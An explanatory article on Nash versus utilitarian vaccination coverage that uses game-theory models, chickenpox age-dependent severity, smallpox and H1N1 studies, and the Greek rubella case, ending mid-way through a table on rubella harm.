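# Nash and utilitarian vaccination coverage: the effects of vaccine cost and age-dependent severity, with chickenpox as a case

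## Two ways to settle how many people are vaccinated

Vaccination coverage is the share of a population that has had a vaccine. Where vaccination is voluntary, each person's decision depends on other people's, because the chance of catching an infection changes with the number of other people who are immune. Nash coverage is the share vaccinated when no one can lower their own expected cost by changing their choice. It is a prediction of what self-interested people will do. Utilitarian coverage is the share vaccinated that minimises the total cost of vaccination and infection over the whole population. A health ministry would aim for this level if it wanted the lowest total cost and could set coverage directly.

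In theory, Nash coverage is lower than utilitarian coverage for most infections, because people who get vaccinated protect others but receive nothing for doing so. Chickenpox may be an exception because it is usually mild in children and much more dangerous in adults. If only part of the population is vaccinated, some of the rest will catch it later in life than they otherwise would.

### Chickenpox and its vaccine

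Chickenpox, or varicella, is the illness that follows a first infection with the varicella-zoster virus. A healthy child typically has a few days of fever and an itchy rash of 250 to 500 spots, and is then immune for life. The virus remains dormant in the nerves and can reactivate decades later as shingles. (Contact with people who have chickenpox may renew an adult's immunity against shingles, an effect known as exogenous boosting.)

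Chickenpox spreads very easily. According to the World Health Organization's position paper on the vaccine (WHO, 2025), between 61% and 100% of non-immune people who share a household with a case become infected. Before vaccination, more than 90% of people in temperate countries had chickenpox before adolescence, and fewer than 5% of adults were still susceptible. In the tropics, infection tends to come later, for uncertain reasons, and more adults remain at risk.

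Chickenpox is much more likely to kill adults than children. *Chapter 22* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's vaccine handbook (Lopez, Harrington and Marin, 2021) gives a fatality rate of about 1 per 100,000 cases at ages 1 to 14, 6 per 100,000 at ages 15 to 19, and 21 per 100,000 in adults. The WHO similarly estimates that adults are 20 to 25 times as likely to die as pre-school children. Adults made up only 7% of American cases before the vaccine, but at the handbook's rates they would account for at least half of the deaths.

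Models usually reduce all this to one number, the severity ratio (s), which is the harm from an infection in an adult divided by the harm from one in a child. Its value depends on how harm is measured. The handbook's figures for deaths give a ratio of about 21. Hospital admissions run at 1 to 2 per 1,000 cases in healthy children and 14 per 1,000 in adults, which gives a ratio between 7 and 14. A single ratio also leaves out that infants under one year have more complications than older children, and that an infection early in pregnancy can, in rare cases, damage the fetus.

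The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus, which Michiaki Takahashi and colleagues in Japan developed in the 1970s from a sample from a boy with chickenpox. Germany and Sweden licensed it in 1984 and the United States in 1995. By 2024, 56 countries offered it, either to all children or to certain risk groups. A review of 42 studies, which WHO cites, found that one dose prevented 81% of all chickenpox cases and 98% of moderate or severe ones, while two doses prevented 92% of all cases. Doctors call chickenpox that begins more than 42 days after vaccination a breakthrough infection. Most breakthrough infections are mild, often with fewer than 50 spots, but Lopez and colleagues note that a quarter or more of those after a single dose look much like chickenpox in an unvaccinated child.

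### Contagion and the elimination threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Suppose that R0 is 8. If half the population is immune, half of those eight contacts come to nothing and each case infects four others, so the infection continues to spread. It can no longer persist once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. With a perfect vaccine given at birth to a share p of the population, and with people mixing at random, that point comes when

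R0 × (1 − p) = 1, so p = 1 − 1/R0.

This is the elimination threshold. For R0 = 8 it is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. A more contagious infection has a higher threshold, nearly 92% at R0 = 12.

Unvaccinated people gain some protection well before coverage reaches the threshold, because fewer people around them are infectious. This indirect protection is called herd immunity, although many writers reserve the term for coverage above the threshold, where the infection dies out. At lower coverage, the protection appears as a drop in the force of infection, the yearly rate at which a susceptible person becomes infected. If the force of infection is 0.2 per year at every age, a susceptible person goes five years on average before catching the disease. If vaccinating other people halves the rate to 0.1, the average wait is ten years. Some people will then escape infection altogether, and those who are infected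 will be older on average. This rise in the average age at infection is called the age shift.

### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only their own choice. In a two-player game, each player has to consider how the other will respond. A vaccination game with millions of players is simpler in this respect, because one family in a city of a million cannot noticeably change the coverage. The family therefore takes the coverage as given and considers only whether the vaccine is worth having at that level.

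People vaccinate when the private benefit of vaccination is larger than the vaccine cost, c, and decline when it is smaller. The vaccine cost is everything a vaccination costs the person or family. The private benefit is the expected infection cost of an unvaccinated person minus that of a vaccinated person at the current coverage, p. If the vaccine is perfect, a vaccinated person has no infection cost, so the private benefit is the expected infection cost of an unvaccinated person, L(p). Nash coverage is then the coverage at which L(p) = c, or zero if c is larger than L(0), the expected infection cost when nobody is vaccinated.

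A planner looks at a different expression, the average cost per head:

C(p) = p × c + (1 − p) × L(p).

The first term is the cost of vaccinating a share p, and the second is the expected cost of infection among the rest. Utilitarian coverage is the value of p that minimizes C(p).

Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, calculated both coverages for a possible bioterrorist attack on the United States. People in their model either take the smallpox vaccine in advance or seek it only if an attack comes. Death is the only harm counted. The vaccine kills one recipient in a million, smallpox kills 30% of those infected, and the chance of an attack is 1%. Coverage reaches 19% when people act in their own interest, but expected deaths are lowest at 47%.

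At the Nash coverage of 19%, the model's figures imply about 0.19 expected deaths per million people from advance vaccination and 0.81 from the attack, or one in total. At the optimum of 47%, they imply 0.47 from advance vaccination and about 0.18 from the attack, or 0.65 in total. Self-interested choice therefore leads to 54% more deaths than the optimum, and exactly as many as vaccinating everybody. With a perfect vaccine, the match with full vaccination holds at any Nash coverage where some people vaccinate and others do not. Neither group can gain by switching, so both face the same expected cost. For the vaccinated that cost is c, so the population average is also c, just as it would be if everybody were vaccinated.

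Bauch and colleagues then repeated the calculation 100,000 times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Nash coverage never exceeded the optimum, and the extra deaths averaged 22%. This is because in their model each additional vaccination can only reduce the risk to other people, and smallpox is equally dangerous whenever a person catches it.

The two coverages differ because of the external effect, the change that one person's vaccination makes to other people's expected costs. Suppose a vaccination costs a family 10 units and spares it 8 units of expected illness, so the family declines. If the vaccination would also have spared other people 5 units, the refusal leaves the population as a whole 3 units worse off. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of such problems across medicine, identifies free riding with this situation, where the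 cost exceeds the private benefit but is lower than the private and external benefits together.

An external effect can also be a harm. Suppose the same vaccination spares the family 12 units but adds 5 to the expected costs of others. The family accepts and is 2 units better off, but the population as a whole is 3 units worse off. *Epidemiological game-theory dynamics of chickenpox vaccination in the USA and Israel* identifies two such harms. Unvaccinated people catch the disease when they are older and suffer more from it, and vaccinated people are more likely to have a breakthrough infection. When the model includes both effects, the usual order of Nash and utilitarian coverage can reverse in either country.

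Harmful external effects can also create an unstable equilibrium. In the smallpox model, the Nash coverage is stable, which means that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. If coverage slips, the risk of going without the vaccine rises and more people choose to have it, because L(p) always falls as coverage grows. Where infection is more severe later in life, L(p) may rise with coverage over some range, so each new vaccination makes the vaccine more attractive to people who are still unvaccinated. A population can then also have a tipping coverage, an unstable Nash coverage below which coverage falls and above which it rises.

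### Whose costs count

Vaccine cost includes the price, the time a family spends on the appointment, side effects and the risk parents perceive, accurate or not. For chickenpox, the actual side effects are mostly mild. In trials with about 11,000 children before the vaccine was licensed, 19% had pain at the injection site and 15% had a low fever. More rarely, the vaccine that combines chickenpox with measles, mumps and rubella causes fever-related seizures, about one more for every 2,300 to 2,700 children who receive it as their first dose than with separate injections. Infection cost covers treatment, lost wages, discomfort and the small chance of lasting disability or death. Both costs must be in the same units, and only their relative size affects the two coverages, so doubling c and every infection cost leaves both coverages unchanged.

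Which costs are included can decide whether a programme looks worthwhile. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2003), in *Cost–benefit analysis of routine childhood vaccination against chickenpox in Taiwan*, modelled 300,000 children and compared vaccinating 95% of them at 15 months with vaccinating none. They interviewed the families of 178 patients to estimate the cost of a case. Doctor visits cost about 810 New Taiwan dollars per case. Parents and other relatives lost an average of 1.85 days of work, worth about 3,500 New Taiwan dollars.

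Vaccinating the children would cost 428 million dollars. It would save 147 million in treatment, so the health payer would get back 0.34 dollars for each dollar spent. It would also save 733 million in indirect costs, nearly all from lost work. Counting both, society would get back 2.06 dollars for each dollar spent. The programme would therefore pay for itself only if the count included the work parents miss while at home. In that case, it would do so at any vaccine price up to 3,093 dollars, about twice the 1,500 that the study assumed.

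Hsu and colleagues also asked the families how much they would pay for a vaccination programme. The average answer was 729 dollars, less than half the price of the vaccine, so the programme failed on this measure too. This is weak evidence about the private benefit, because the question described a lower risk of death and long-term disability, which are both very rare, and did not mention the days off work that make up most of the cost of a typical case.

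These figures also aren't enough to find the utilitarian coverage, because the study compared only one high level of coverage with none, and finding the lowest total cost requires the levels in between. The study also followed the children only to age 20 and left out shingles. The authors warned that low coverage could shift infections to older age groups and undermine the economic result.

Within a single model, utilitarian coverage is by definition the coverage with the lowest total cost, so Nash coverage can never have a lower one. When Nash coverage is higher than utilitarian coverage, the reverse of the usual order, self-interest has therefore led to too much vaccination rather than too little.

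Nash coverage and the optimum can be compared fairly only if both are calculated from the same kinds of costs. Suppose an analyst predicts Nash coverage from everything that families stand to lose, including wages, but calculates the optimum from the health payer's bills alone. The optimum may then fall below Nash coverage only because it omits lost wages, even if the age shift harms no one. When both calculations include the same kinds of costs, diseases and countries can still differ in which coverage is larger and in how much the population loses at Nash coverage. The gap between the two coverages is a poor guide to that loss, because a large gap can cause little loss if total cost hardly changes with coverage near its minimum.

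## Free riding when severity is the same at every age

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, set out what has become the standard model of voluntary vaccination against childhood diseases. In this model, infection is equally severe at every age, so vaccination does no harm by raising the average age of infection. Nash coverage is then lower than utilitarian coverage whenever the cost of the vaccine is above zero but below the cost of the disease.

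Parents in the model decide once, at birth, whether to vaccinate their child. Vaccination gives complete, lifelong protection, as does recovery from the infection. All families face the same costs and know the risks. The infection is endemic, meaning it circulates permanently, and coverage has been constant for long enough that the yearly number of cases has settled.

Only relative costs matter, so Bauch and Earn divide the vaccine cost by the infection cost and call the result r. If a vaccination costs a family 10 units and an infection costs 100, r is 0.1. With the cost of one infection set to 1, the expected infection cost of an unvaccinated person, L(p), is their lifetime probability of catching the disease.

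### The risk of going without the vaccine

When the number of cases is steady, each case infects one other person on average. A case would infect R0 people if everyone were susceptible, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. For R0 = 8, that is 12.5%. This share does not depend on coverage as long as the infection persists. With higher coverage, fewer babies start out susceptible, but cases are rarer, so those babies stay susceptible for longer.

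In the model, people die at the same rate at every age, so 12.5% of those who die each year are still susceptible. Suppose half of all babies are vaccinated. Every 1,000 births then add 500 people to the susceptible group. Births equal deaths, so 125 people leave the group over the same period by dying without having caught the disease. The group stays the same size, so the other 375 must leave it by catching the disease. An unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection is therefore 375 out of 500, or 75%.

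For any coverage p below the elimination threshold, the same count gives

L(p) = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − p)).

At or above the threshold, the infection dies out and the risk is zero. For R0 = 8, the risk is 87.5% when nobody vaccinates and 50% when 75% of babies are vaccinated. It then drops to zero as coverage rises from 75% to the threshold of 87.5%.

### Nash coverage

Families are indifferent between vaccinating and declining when the risk equals the relative cost of the vaccine:

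r = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − p)).

Moving the terms around gives R0 × (1 − p) = 1/(1 − r), and so

Nash coverage = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − r)).

Nash coverage is zero when r is at least 1 − 1/R0 (0.875 for R0 = 8), because the vaccine then costs at least as much as the risk it removes, even if nobody else is vaccinated. The table gives results for several vaccine costs, with costs per head measured in infections. Utilitarian coverage is 87.5% in every row.

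| Relative vaccine cost, r | Nash coverage | Share of all people who catch the disease at Nash coverage | Cost per head at Nash coverage | Cost per head at utilitarian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.4% | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 50% | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.875 | 0% | 87.5% | 0.875 | 0.766 |

These Nash coverages are stable, like the one for smallpox. At r = 0.5, the risk of going unvaccinated rises to 58% if coverage drops from 75% to 70%, and falls to 37.5% if coverage increases to 80%. Molina and Earn (2015), in *Game theory of pre-emptive vaccination before bioterrorism or accidental release of smallpox*, call this property convergent stability, meaning that in a population slightly away from the equilibrium, people whose choices are closer to it do better than the rest.

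Bauch and Earn used the model to study vaccine scares, in which parents start to believe that a vaccine is more dangerous than they had thought. They concluded that a scare tends to reduce uptake more for highly contagious infections such as measles and whooping cough. Under the formula, this is true of a scare that stops vaccination altogether, because coverage for these infections starts higher. A milder scare reduces coverage less for highly contagious infections than for others. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, Nash coverage falls from 72% to 50% for an infection with R0 = 4, but only from 93% to 87.5% for one with R0 = 16.

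They also concluded that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if parents come to see the vaccine as much safer. Nash coverage returns to its old level as soon as r does, but the incentive to resume vaccinating can be much weaker than the incentive to stop was. Suppose that R0 is 8 and parents believe for a time that the vaccine is three times as bad as the disease. Each family then expects to gain more than two units by declining. Once r is back at 0.1, a family gains less than 0.8 units by vaccinating, even if nobody else vaccinates.

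### Why utilitarian coverage stays at the threshold

For R0 = 8, 125 out of every 1,000 people go through life with neither the vaccine nor the disease, at any coverage up to the threshold. The other 875 have one or the other. Each extra vaccination therefore replaces exactly one infection, until coverage reaches 87.5% and there are no infections left to replace. The algebra gives the same answer. Putting the formula for L(p) into the average cost per head,

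C(p) = p × r + (1 − p) × L(p) = (1 − 1/R0) − (1 − r) × p.

Up to the elimination threshold, each percentage point of coverage changes the total cost by the same amount, because it replaces infections that cost 1 with vaccinations that cost r. If r is below 1, the total cost falls until coverage reaches the threshold, then rises because further vaccinations prevent no infections. Utilitarian coverage is therefore 87.5% whether r is 0.1 or 0.8. If r is above 1, the vaccine costs more than the disease and the best coverage is zero.

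Vaccinating a child also prevents infections in other people, which the family does not take into account. When nobody else is vaccinated, it prevents an average of 0.875 infections in the child and 0.125 in other people. At 75% coverage, an unvaccinated child has a 50% chance of catching the disease, so vaccination prevents an average of half an infection in the child and half in other people. Near the threshold, almost all of the prevented infection is in other people. In this model, the effect on other people is always a benefit, and it grows as coverage rises and the child's own benefit shrinks.

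As with smallpox, the average cost per head at Nash coverage equals the vaccine cost, r, as long as some families vaccinate. At utilitarian coverage, 87.5% of people bear the vaccine cost and the rest bear none, so the average is 0.875r. Free riding therefore raises the total cost by one seventh, or about 14%. The increase is the same at r = 0.1, where the coverage gap is 1.4 percentage points, and at r = 0.8, where the gap is 50 points. In general the increase is 1/(R0 − 1), which is a third for R0 = 4 and a fifteenth for R0 = 16, because fewer people can safely go without the vaccine when the infection is more contagious.

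### Why voluntary vaccination stops short of elimination

At the elimination threshold, an unvaccinated person has no risk of infection, so any vaccine cost above zero outweighs the benefit of vaccination. Coverage therefore stops below the threshold, where the remaining risk equals the vaccine cost. A cheaper or safer vaccine brings coverage closer to the threshold but never all the way. Chalub, Doutor and colleagues (2023), in *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination*, infer that reaching herd immunity requires either further incentives to vaccinate or penalties for declining, such as exclusion from school.

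The same obstacle appears in models where parents react to recent cases rather than calculate a lifetime risk. *Statistical physics of vaccination*, a review by Wang, Bauch and colleagues (2016), describes a simulation of a measles-like infection with R0 = 15. In the simulation, 75% of parents always vaccinate and the rest respond to how common the disease has been over the past few months. Uptake climbs as high as 96% after a bad outbreak, above the elimination threshold of about 93%. Cases then become rare, uptake falls and the disease returns, roughly every 12 years. Average uptake stays below 80%. In models of this type, elimination is possible only if the share of parents who always vaccinate exceeds the threshold.

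Western countries have kept coverage against polio and diphtheria above the estimated thresholds for decades. Wang and colleagues attribute this to vaccination that was in effect compulsory. This explanation fits smallpox less well, because the disease disappeared in the 1970s even though vaccination was voluntary in many places. It may have disappeared partly because health workers looked for cases and offered the vaccine to the people around them, whose risk was far above the average in the model.

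Ignorance can help too. *Optimal vaccination choice, vaccination games, and rational exemption* (2009) proves that elimination is impossible if families know about herd immunity, and suggests that limited information might explain why some populations vaccinate almost everyone. For R0 = 8, a family that still thinks of the disease as it was before the vaccine would put the risk at 87.5% whatever the coverage. If all families thought so and r was below 0.875, all of them would vaccinate. (Whether real parents reason as the model assumes is a separate question.)

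Coverage also takes time to reach a steady state. When a vaccine is new, the disease is common and the private benefit of vaccination is high. Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, modelled the first years of a free programme, treating children born in different years as players who face different risks. Nash coverage was 100% for children born in the first few years, but it dropped significantly within two to five years of the programme's start. It then either settled at a lower level or swung widely from one birth year to the next. High uptake at the start of a programme is therefore not evidence against later free riding.

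### How far this is a prisoner's dilemma

Writers on vaccination often compare free riding to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Wang and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 dollars and the other player gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 2 dollars less than if both had cooperated.

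With R0 = 8 and r = 0.5, a family does better to vaccinate whenever coverage is below 75%. Family and population interests conflict only between 75% and 87.5%, where each family gains by declining but the population would gain from more vaccination. Wang and colleagues accordingly limit the comparison to high coverage. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* lists other games that vaccination can resemble, depending on the disease and on social norms. One of these, the snowdrift game, fits the Bauch–Earn model better. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer that the other dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, the term that *The Vaccination Game* (2005) uses, which means that the more people do something, the less reason anyone else has to do it.

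The benefits of cooperation are also distributed differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are better off if both cooperate, but when a government raises vaccination coverage from the Nash level to the optimum, only the people who remain unvaccinated gain. With r = 0.5 again, coverage rises from 75% to 87.5%. The 75% who were already vaccinating still have a cost of 0.5. Another 12.5% now have a vaccine cost of 0.5 instead of a 50% risk of an infection that costs 1, so they are no better or worse off. The remaining 12.5% no longer have any risk of infection, so their expected cost falls from 0.5 to 0.

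Nobody loses from the change, but people who vaccinate gain nothing from it, so they have no selfish reason to support it. Molina and Earn describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each bears only a small part of the damage. Here the shared resource is herd immunity, and people use it up by declining to vaccinate.

### The idea before game theory

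In 1986, before anyone had modelled vaccination as a game, the epidemiologists Fine and Clarkson compared private and public interests in *Individual versus public priorities in the determination of optimal vaccination policies*. They argued that well-informed individuals who act in their own interest will choose a lower uptake than is best for the community, because they benefit from the immunity of others.

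Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator (1991), in *Externalities and compulsory vaccinations*, showed that when people differ, forcing everyone to vaccinate can be worse than leaving them free to choose. With a perfect vaccine, compulsion leaves each person with their own vaccine cost and no risk of infection. Those who vaccinate under free choice are in the same position, while those who decline do so because they prefer the risk of infection to the vaccine. Nobody is therefore worse off than under compulsion, and people with a high vaccine cost, for example because of an allergy, may be much better off. Taxes or subsidies can then bring uptake closer to the optimum.

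In the Bauch–Earn model, where all families have the same costs, vaccinating everyone does not lower total cost compared with free choice. Free choice still does not reach the optimum. Compulsory vaccination would reduce total cost, but only if it stopped at the threshold and left one person in eight unvaccinated.

Geoffard and Philipson (1997) analyzed the market for vaccines in *Disease Eradication*. Demand depends on how common the disease is, so a successful vaccine reduces demand for itself. They argued that private markets would therefore not eradicate a disease, and that price subsidies would have difficulty doing so, because a lower price raises demand but the resulting fall in cases lowers it again. Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018) recount in *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* that early descriptions of the vaccination dilemma did not use the terms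 of game theory. The papers by Bauch, Earn and Galvani in 2003 and 2004 were the first to present it as a Nash equilibrium.

### A single outbreak

The calculation for childhood diseases depends on a steady flow of births and cases, but some vaccination decisions concern a single epidemic, such as a flu season. Xin and colleagues analyse a case in which the vaccine is perfect and people can be vaccinated only before the outbreak. Nash coverage is again lower than the optimum if the vaccine costs less than the initial risk. The optimum is again the elimination threshold if an infection costs at least as much as a vaccination. With R0 = 2 and r = 0.5, their equations give a Nash coverage of about 31% and an optimum of 50%.

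They also found that raising coverage the last few points to the threshold can save money even when a vaccination costs up to twice as much as an infection. An epidemic continues after each case begins to infect fewer than one other person on average, because many people are still infectious by then. Near the threshold, one extra vaccination prevents about two infections, compared with exactly one in the endemic model. At that price, vaccinating nobody may still be the best policy if coverage would have to start from zero.

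### Smallpox and the option to wait

In Bauch and colleagues' smallpox model, the Nash coverage of 19% and the optimum of 47% are both far below the elimination threshold, which is 80% for their R0 of 5. Both are low because people can still be vaccinated after an attack. The attack initially exposes 5,000 people, and two weeks later health authorities start vaccinating 10% of the population per day until no susceptible people remain. At the Nash coverage, the model's figures imply that someone who waits to be vaccinated has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of catching smallpox if an attack happens.

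The size of the shortfall depends on guesses about the attack and the response. Across the 100,000 runs with varied parameters, Nash coverage averaged 48% and the optimum 65%. Polls at the time found that about 60% of Americans would choose to have the vaccine in advance, about three times the Nash coverage of 19% in the main calculation. Bauch and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the danger. Raising the assumed attack risk from 1% to 4.7% would bring Nash coverage to 60%.

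Molina and Earn revisited the problem using five versions of the emergency response. The pace of vaccination depends on news of cases in some versions and on clinic capacity in others. They found that a stronger response often saves no lives. If people expect a faster response, fewer of them get vaccinated in advance, and the two effects cancel out, leaving the risk of death at about one in a million.

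A stronger response reduces deaths only once it is good enough that nobody vaccinates in advance. If clinics worked at a constant rate and opened without delay, vaccinating 1.5% of the population per day would be enough to reach that point. A delay increases the effort needed, and in some versions of the model even a modest delay makes that effort impractical. In those cases, if the delay cannot be shortened, the only practical way to reduce deaths is to make the vaccine safer.

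### Pandemic influenza

Timing matters differently once an epidemic has started. *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest* (Shim, Meyers and Galvani, 2011) studies the 2009 influenza pandemic in the United States, where the vaccine was not readily available until late October. The model has five age groups and takes its contact rates from a large survey of daily contacts. With an R0 of 1.4, 41% of the population catches the virus if no one is vaccinated.

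The vaccine is free, but getting vaccinated costs each person 20 dollars in time and travel, plus about 2 dollars for the risk of side effects. Infection costs range from about 200 dollars for a working-age adult or child who needs no medical care to just over 1 million dollars for a death. Unlike the Bauch–Earn model, this one assumes that the vaccine gives only partial protection and that severity varies with age. But it covers only one season, so vaccination cannot postpone infections by years.

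If vaccination takes place three weeks before the epidemic's peak, Nash coverage is 76% and utilitarian coverage is 82%. Per 100,000 people, vaccination at the Nash level prevents almost as many hospital admissions as at the utilitarian level (179 versus 182) and the same number of deaths (nine). If vaccination takes place three weeks after the peak, Nash coverage falls to 37%, while utilitarian coverage is still 73%. People who have escaped infection until then are at less risk from the rest of the epidemic, so fewer of them think vaccination is worthwhile. At that Nash coverage, 36% of the population still catches the virus, only slightly less than the 41% without any vaccine.

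The two regimes also favour different age groups. With early vaccination, adults aged 25 to 49, who have the most hospital admissions and deaths, and parents of children under five have the strongest self-interest in vaccinating. The utilitarian strategy puts people aged 5 to 24 first because they spread the virus most. Almost no one over 65 is vaccinated under either regime, since many have some immunity from earlier strains and few catch the virus.

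The Nash and utilitarian strategies differ much more when vaccination is late. At the Nash equilibrium, 88% of adults aged 25 to 49 and 23% of people aged 5 to 24 get vaccinated, but nobody in the other age groups does. Under the utilitarian strategy, coverage is also 88% among adults aged 25 to 49, but it is 83% among people aged 5 to 24, 90% among those aged 50 to 64 and 43% among children under five. Self-interest therefore leads to the right coverage in one age group and far too little in three other groups, which a single figure for the whole population would hide.

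## How partial vaccination moves infection to older ages

In the Bauch–Earn model, infection is equally harmful at every age, so only the number of infections matters. With chickenpox or rubella (German measles), age at infection also matters, because partial vaccination prevents some infections but postpones others to a more dangerous age.

### The average age at infection

A small extension of the model shows how long the delay is. Suppose R0 is 8, people live 70 years on average, and they count as adults from age 15.

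In a population of 70,000 with 1,000 births a year, one person in eight, or 8,750 people, is susceptible as long as the infection persists, whatever the coverage. If nobody vaccinates, 1,000 babies join the susceptible group each year and 1,000 people leave it, so people stay susceptible for 8.75 years on average. If half of all babies are vaccinated, only 500 people join and leave each year. The group is as large as before, so the average stay doubles to 17.5 years. At 75% coverage it is 35 years.

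People leave the group either by catching the infection or by dying. Neither risk depends on age in this model, so the average age at infection equals the average stay. Writing p for coverage, as before, and x for R0 × (1 − p),

average age at infection = 70/x.

The force of infection is (x − 1)/70. It falls from 0.1 per year without vaccination to about 0.043 at 50% coverage and 0.014 at 75%.

### The share of adult cases and their number

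Some unvaccinated people reach the age of 15 without having caught the infection. In the model, the adult share of all infections is

exp(−15x/70),

which is 18% without vaccination, 42% at 50% coverage and 65% at 75%. This share rises all the way to the elimination threshold, but the total number of infections falls at the same time. Multiplying the number of infections per birth by the adult share gives

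adult infections per birth = ((x − 1)/8) × exp(−15x/70).

| Coverage | Average age at infection | Infections per 1,000 births | Adult share | Adult infections per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.75 years | 875 | 18% | 158 |
| 29% | 12.3 years | 585 | 30% | 173 |
| 50% | 17.5 years | 375 | 42% | 159 |
| 75% | 35 years | 125 | 65% | 81 |

As vaccination coverage rises, adult infections increase by about a tenth, peak near 29% coverage, and return to their pre-vaccine level at about 51%. At 75% coverage, adults make up nearly two thirds of cases, but only about half as many adults are infected as before the vaccine. A rising adult share of cases therefore does not prove that vaccination has harmed adults.

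### When total harm rises

Even where adult infections increase, infections in children fall by much more. Per 1,000 births, the first percentage point of coverage prevents about 10.9 infections in children and adds about 0.9 in adults. Total harm from infection therefore rises at first only if an adult infection is more than about 12 times as bad as a child's. Below that ratio, every increase in coverage reduces this harm.

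For chickenpox, the ratio for deaths is well above 12, but the ratio for hospital admissions may not be. Even with a ratio of 20, total harm rises by less than 2%, returns to its starting level at about 30% coverage, and is 12% below that level at 50%.

The increase is larger when the infection is more contagious. With R0 = 12, adult infections rise by about 65% and stay above their starting level until coverage reaches 80%. With a severity ratio of 20, total harm rises by up to 17% and stays above its starting level until about 67%. When R0 is below about 5.7, adult infections never rise, because many people already reach adulthood without having caught the disease, and the delay adds few more. For higher values of R0, total harm rises at first if

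s > 1 + exp(15 × R0/70) / (15 × (R0 − 1)/70 − 1).

These calculations are illustrative. Chalub and colleagues also use an R0 of 8, but in their model children become adults at a constant yearly rate instead of on their fifteenth birthday, and adult life lasts 70 years on average. Their numbers differ from those here, but in both cases total infections fall and the share of infections in adults grows as coverage rises.

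Both models assume that people of all ages mix at random, but children mix mostly with other children. The simple model also leaves out waning immunity, which would let some vaccinated people catch the disease as adults, and it describes a steady state that a population may take decades to reach. Within a single seasonal epidemic, fewer cases don't always mean older patients. In the random-mixing simulations in *Exploring the relationship between incidence and the average age of infection during seasonal epidemics*, the average age of infection was highest at or near the peak of the epidemic.

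### Rubella in Greece

Rubella is the clearest example of harm from the age shift, because nearly all of its harm comes from infection in pregnancy. Infection in the early months can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, in which a baby is born with damage to the ears, eyes, heart or brain. Multiple abnormalities can occur in 90% of cases when a woman catches rubella in the first 8 to 10 weeks (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024, *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*). The number of infections among women of childbearing age therefore matters far more than the total.

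Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam (1999), in *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece*, reconstructed what happened when Greece vaccinated some children against rubella and made little effort to reach the rest. The vaccine came on sale in Greece around 1975, and leading paediatricians soon recommended it for children aged 15 months. Private doctors gave it to one-year-olds, but public clinics offered it only on request, to girls aged 10 to 14. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s.

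In studies in Athens over the same period, the share of pregnant women without immunity rose from 11% in 1980 to 24% in 1984–89 and 36% in 1990–91. In the major epidemic that followed in 1993, the average age of patients at health services in and around Athens was 17, compared with about 8.5 in the early 1960s, and 64% were 15 or older. Greece recorded fewer cases overall than in the 1983 epidemic, but a higher rate among people aged 15 and over.

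About six or seven months after the rubella epidemic, the number of babies with congenital rubella rose. Investigators confirmed 25 cases, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of the babies died. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues concluded this was probably the largest epidemic of congenital rubella in Greece since 1950. A smaller rubella outbreak in 1999, again mainly among young adults, led to four more congenital cases.

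The strongest evidence in the study is the rise in susceptibility among pregnant women, because it comes from blood tests and doesn't depend on how well doctors reported cases. It also fits the shift of cases to older ages. If older patients had simply been more likely to see a doctor in 1993, the blood test results would not have changed.

The comparison of congenital cases over time is weaker. Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella, and investigators searched hospital records systematically only after the 1993 epidemic. Doctors reported few cases after the large epidemics of 1973 and 1983, perhaps because they missed many. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues doubt that an epidemic as large as the one in 1993 could have gone unmentioned, but they could not measure the increase.

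They also could not show what would have happened without the vaccine. A falling birth rate raises the age at infection too, because fewer susceptible children enter the population. One bad year is not enough to tell whether vaccination has caused more congenital cases than it has prevented since 1975. Lambach and colleagues write only that a vaccine-induced increase "may have been observed" in Greece and Costa Rica.

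### Why the harm can take 15 years to appear

Frey (2024), in *Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine*, simulated the years after rubella vaccination begins, using birth and death rates from sub-Saharan Africa. Only young children received the vaccine. The number of infections settled at a new level within about five years, but the harm to pregnancies took 15 to 20 years to settle.

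At first, harm fell at every level of coverage, because most women of childbearing age had already had rubella as children and those who hadn't were now less likely to be exposed to it. Harm could increase only about 15 years later, when girls who had been neither vaccinated nor infected were old enough to have children, so an early fall doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit.

Whether harm eventually exceeded its old level depended mostly on R0. The table shows Frey's long-run averages for miscarriages, stillbirths and congenital rubella combined.

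| R0 | Yearly harm per 1,000 births, no vaccination | Yearly harm per 1,000 births, 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |

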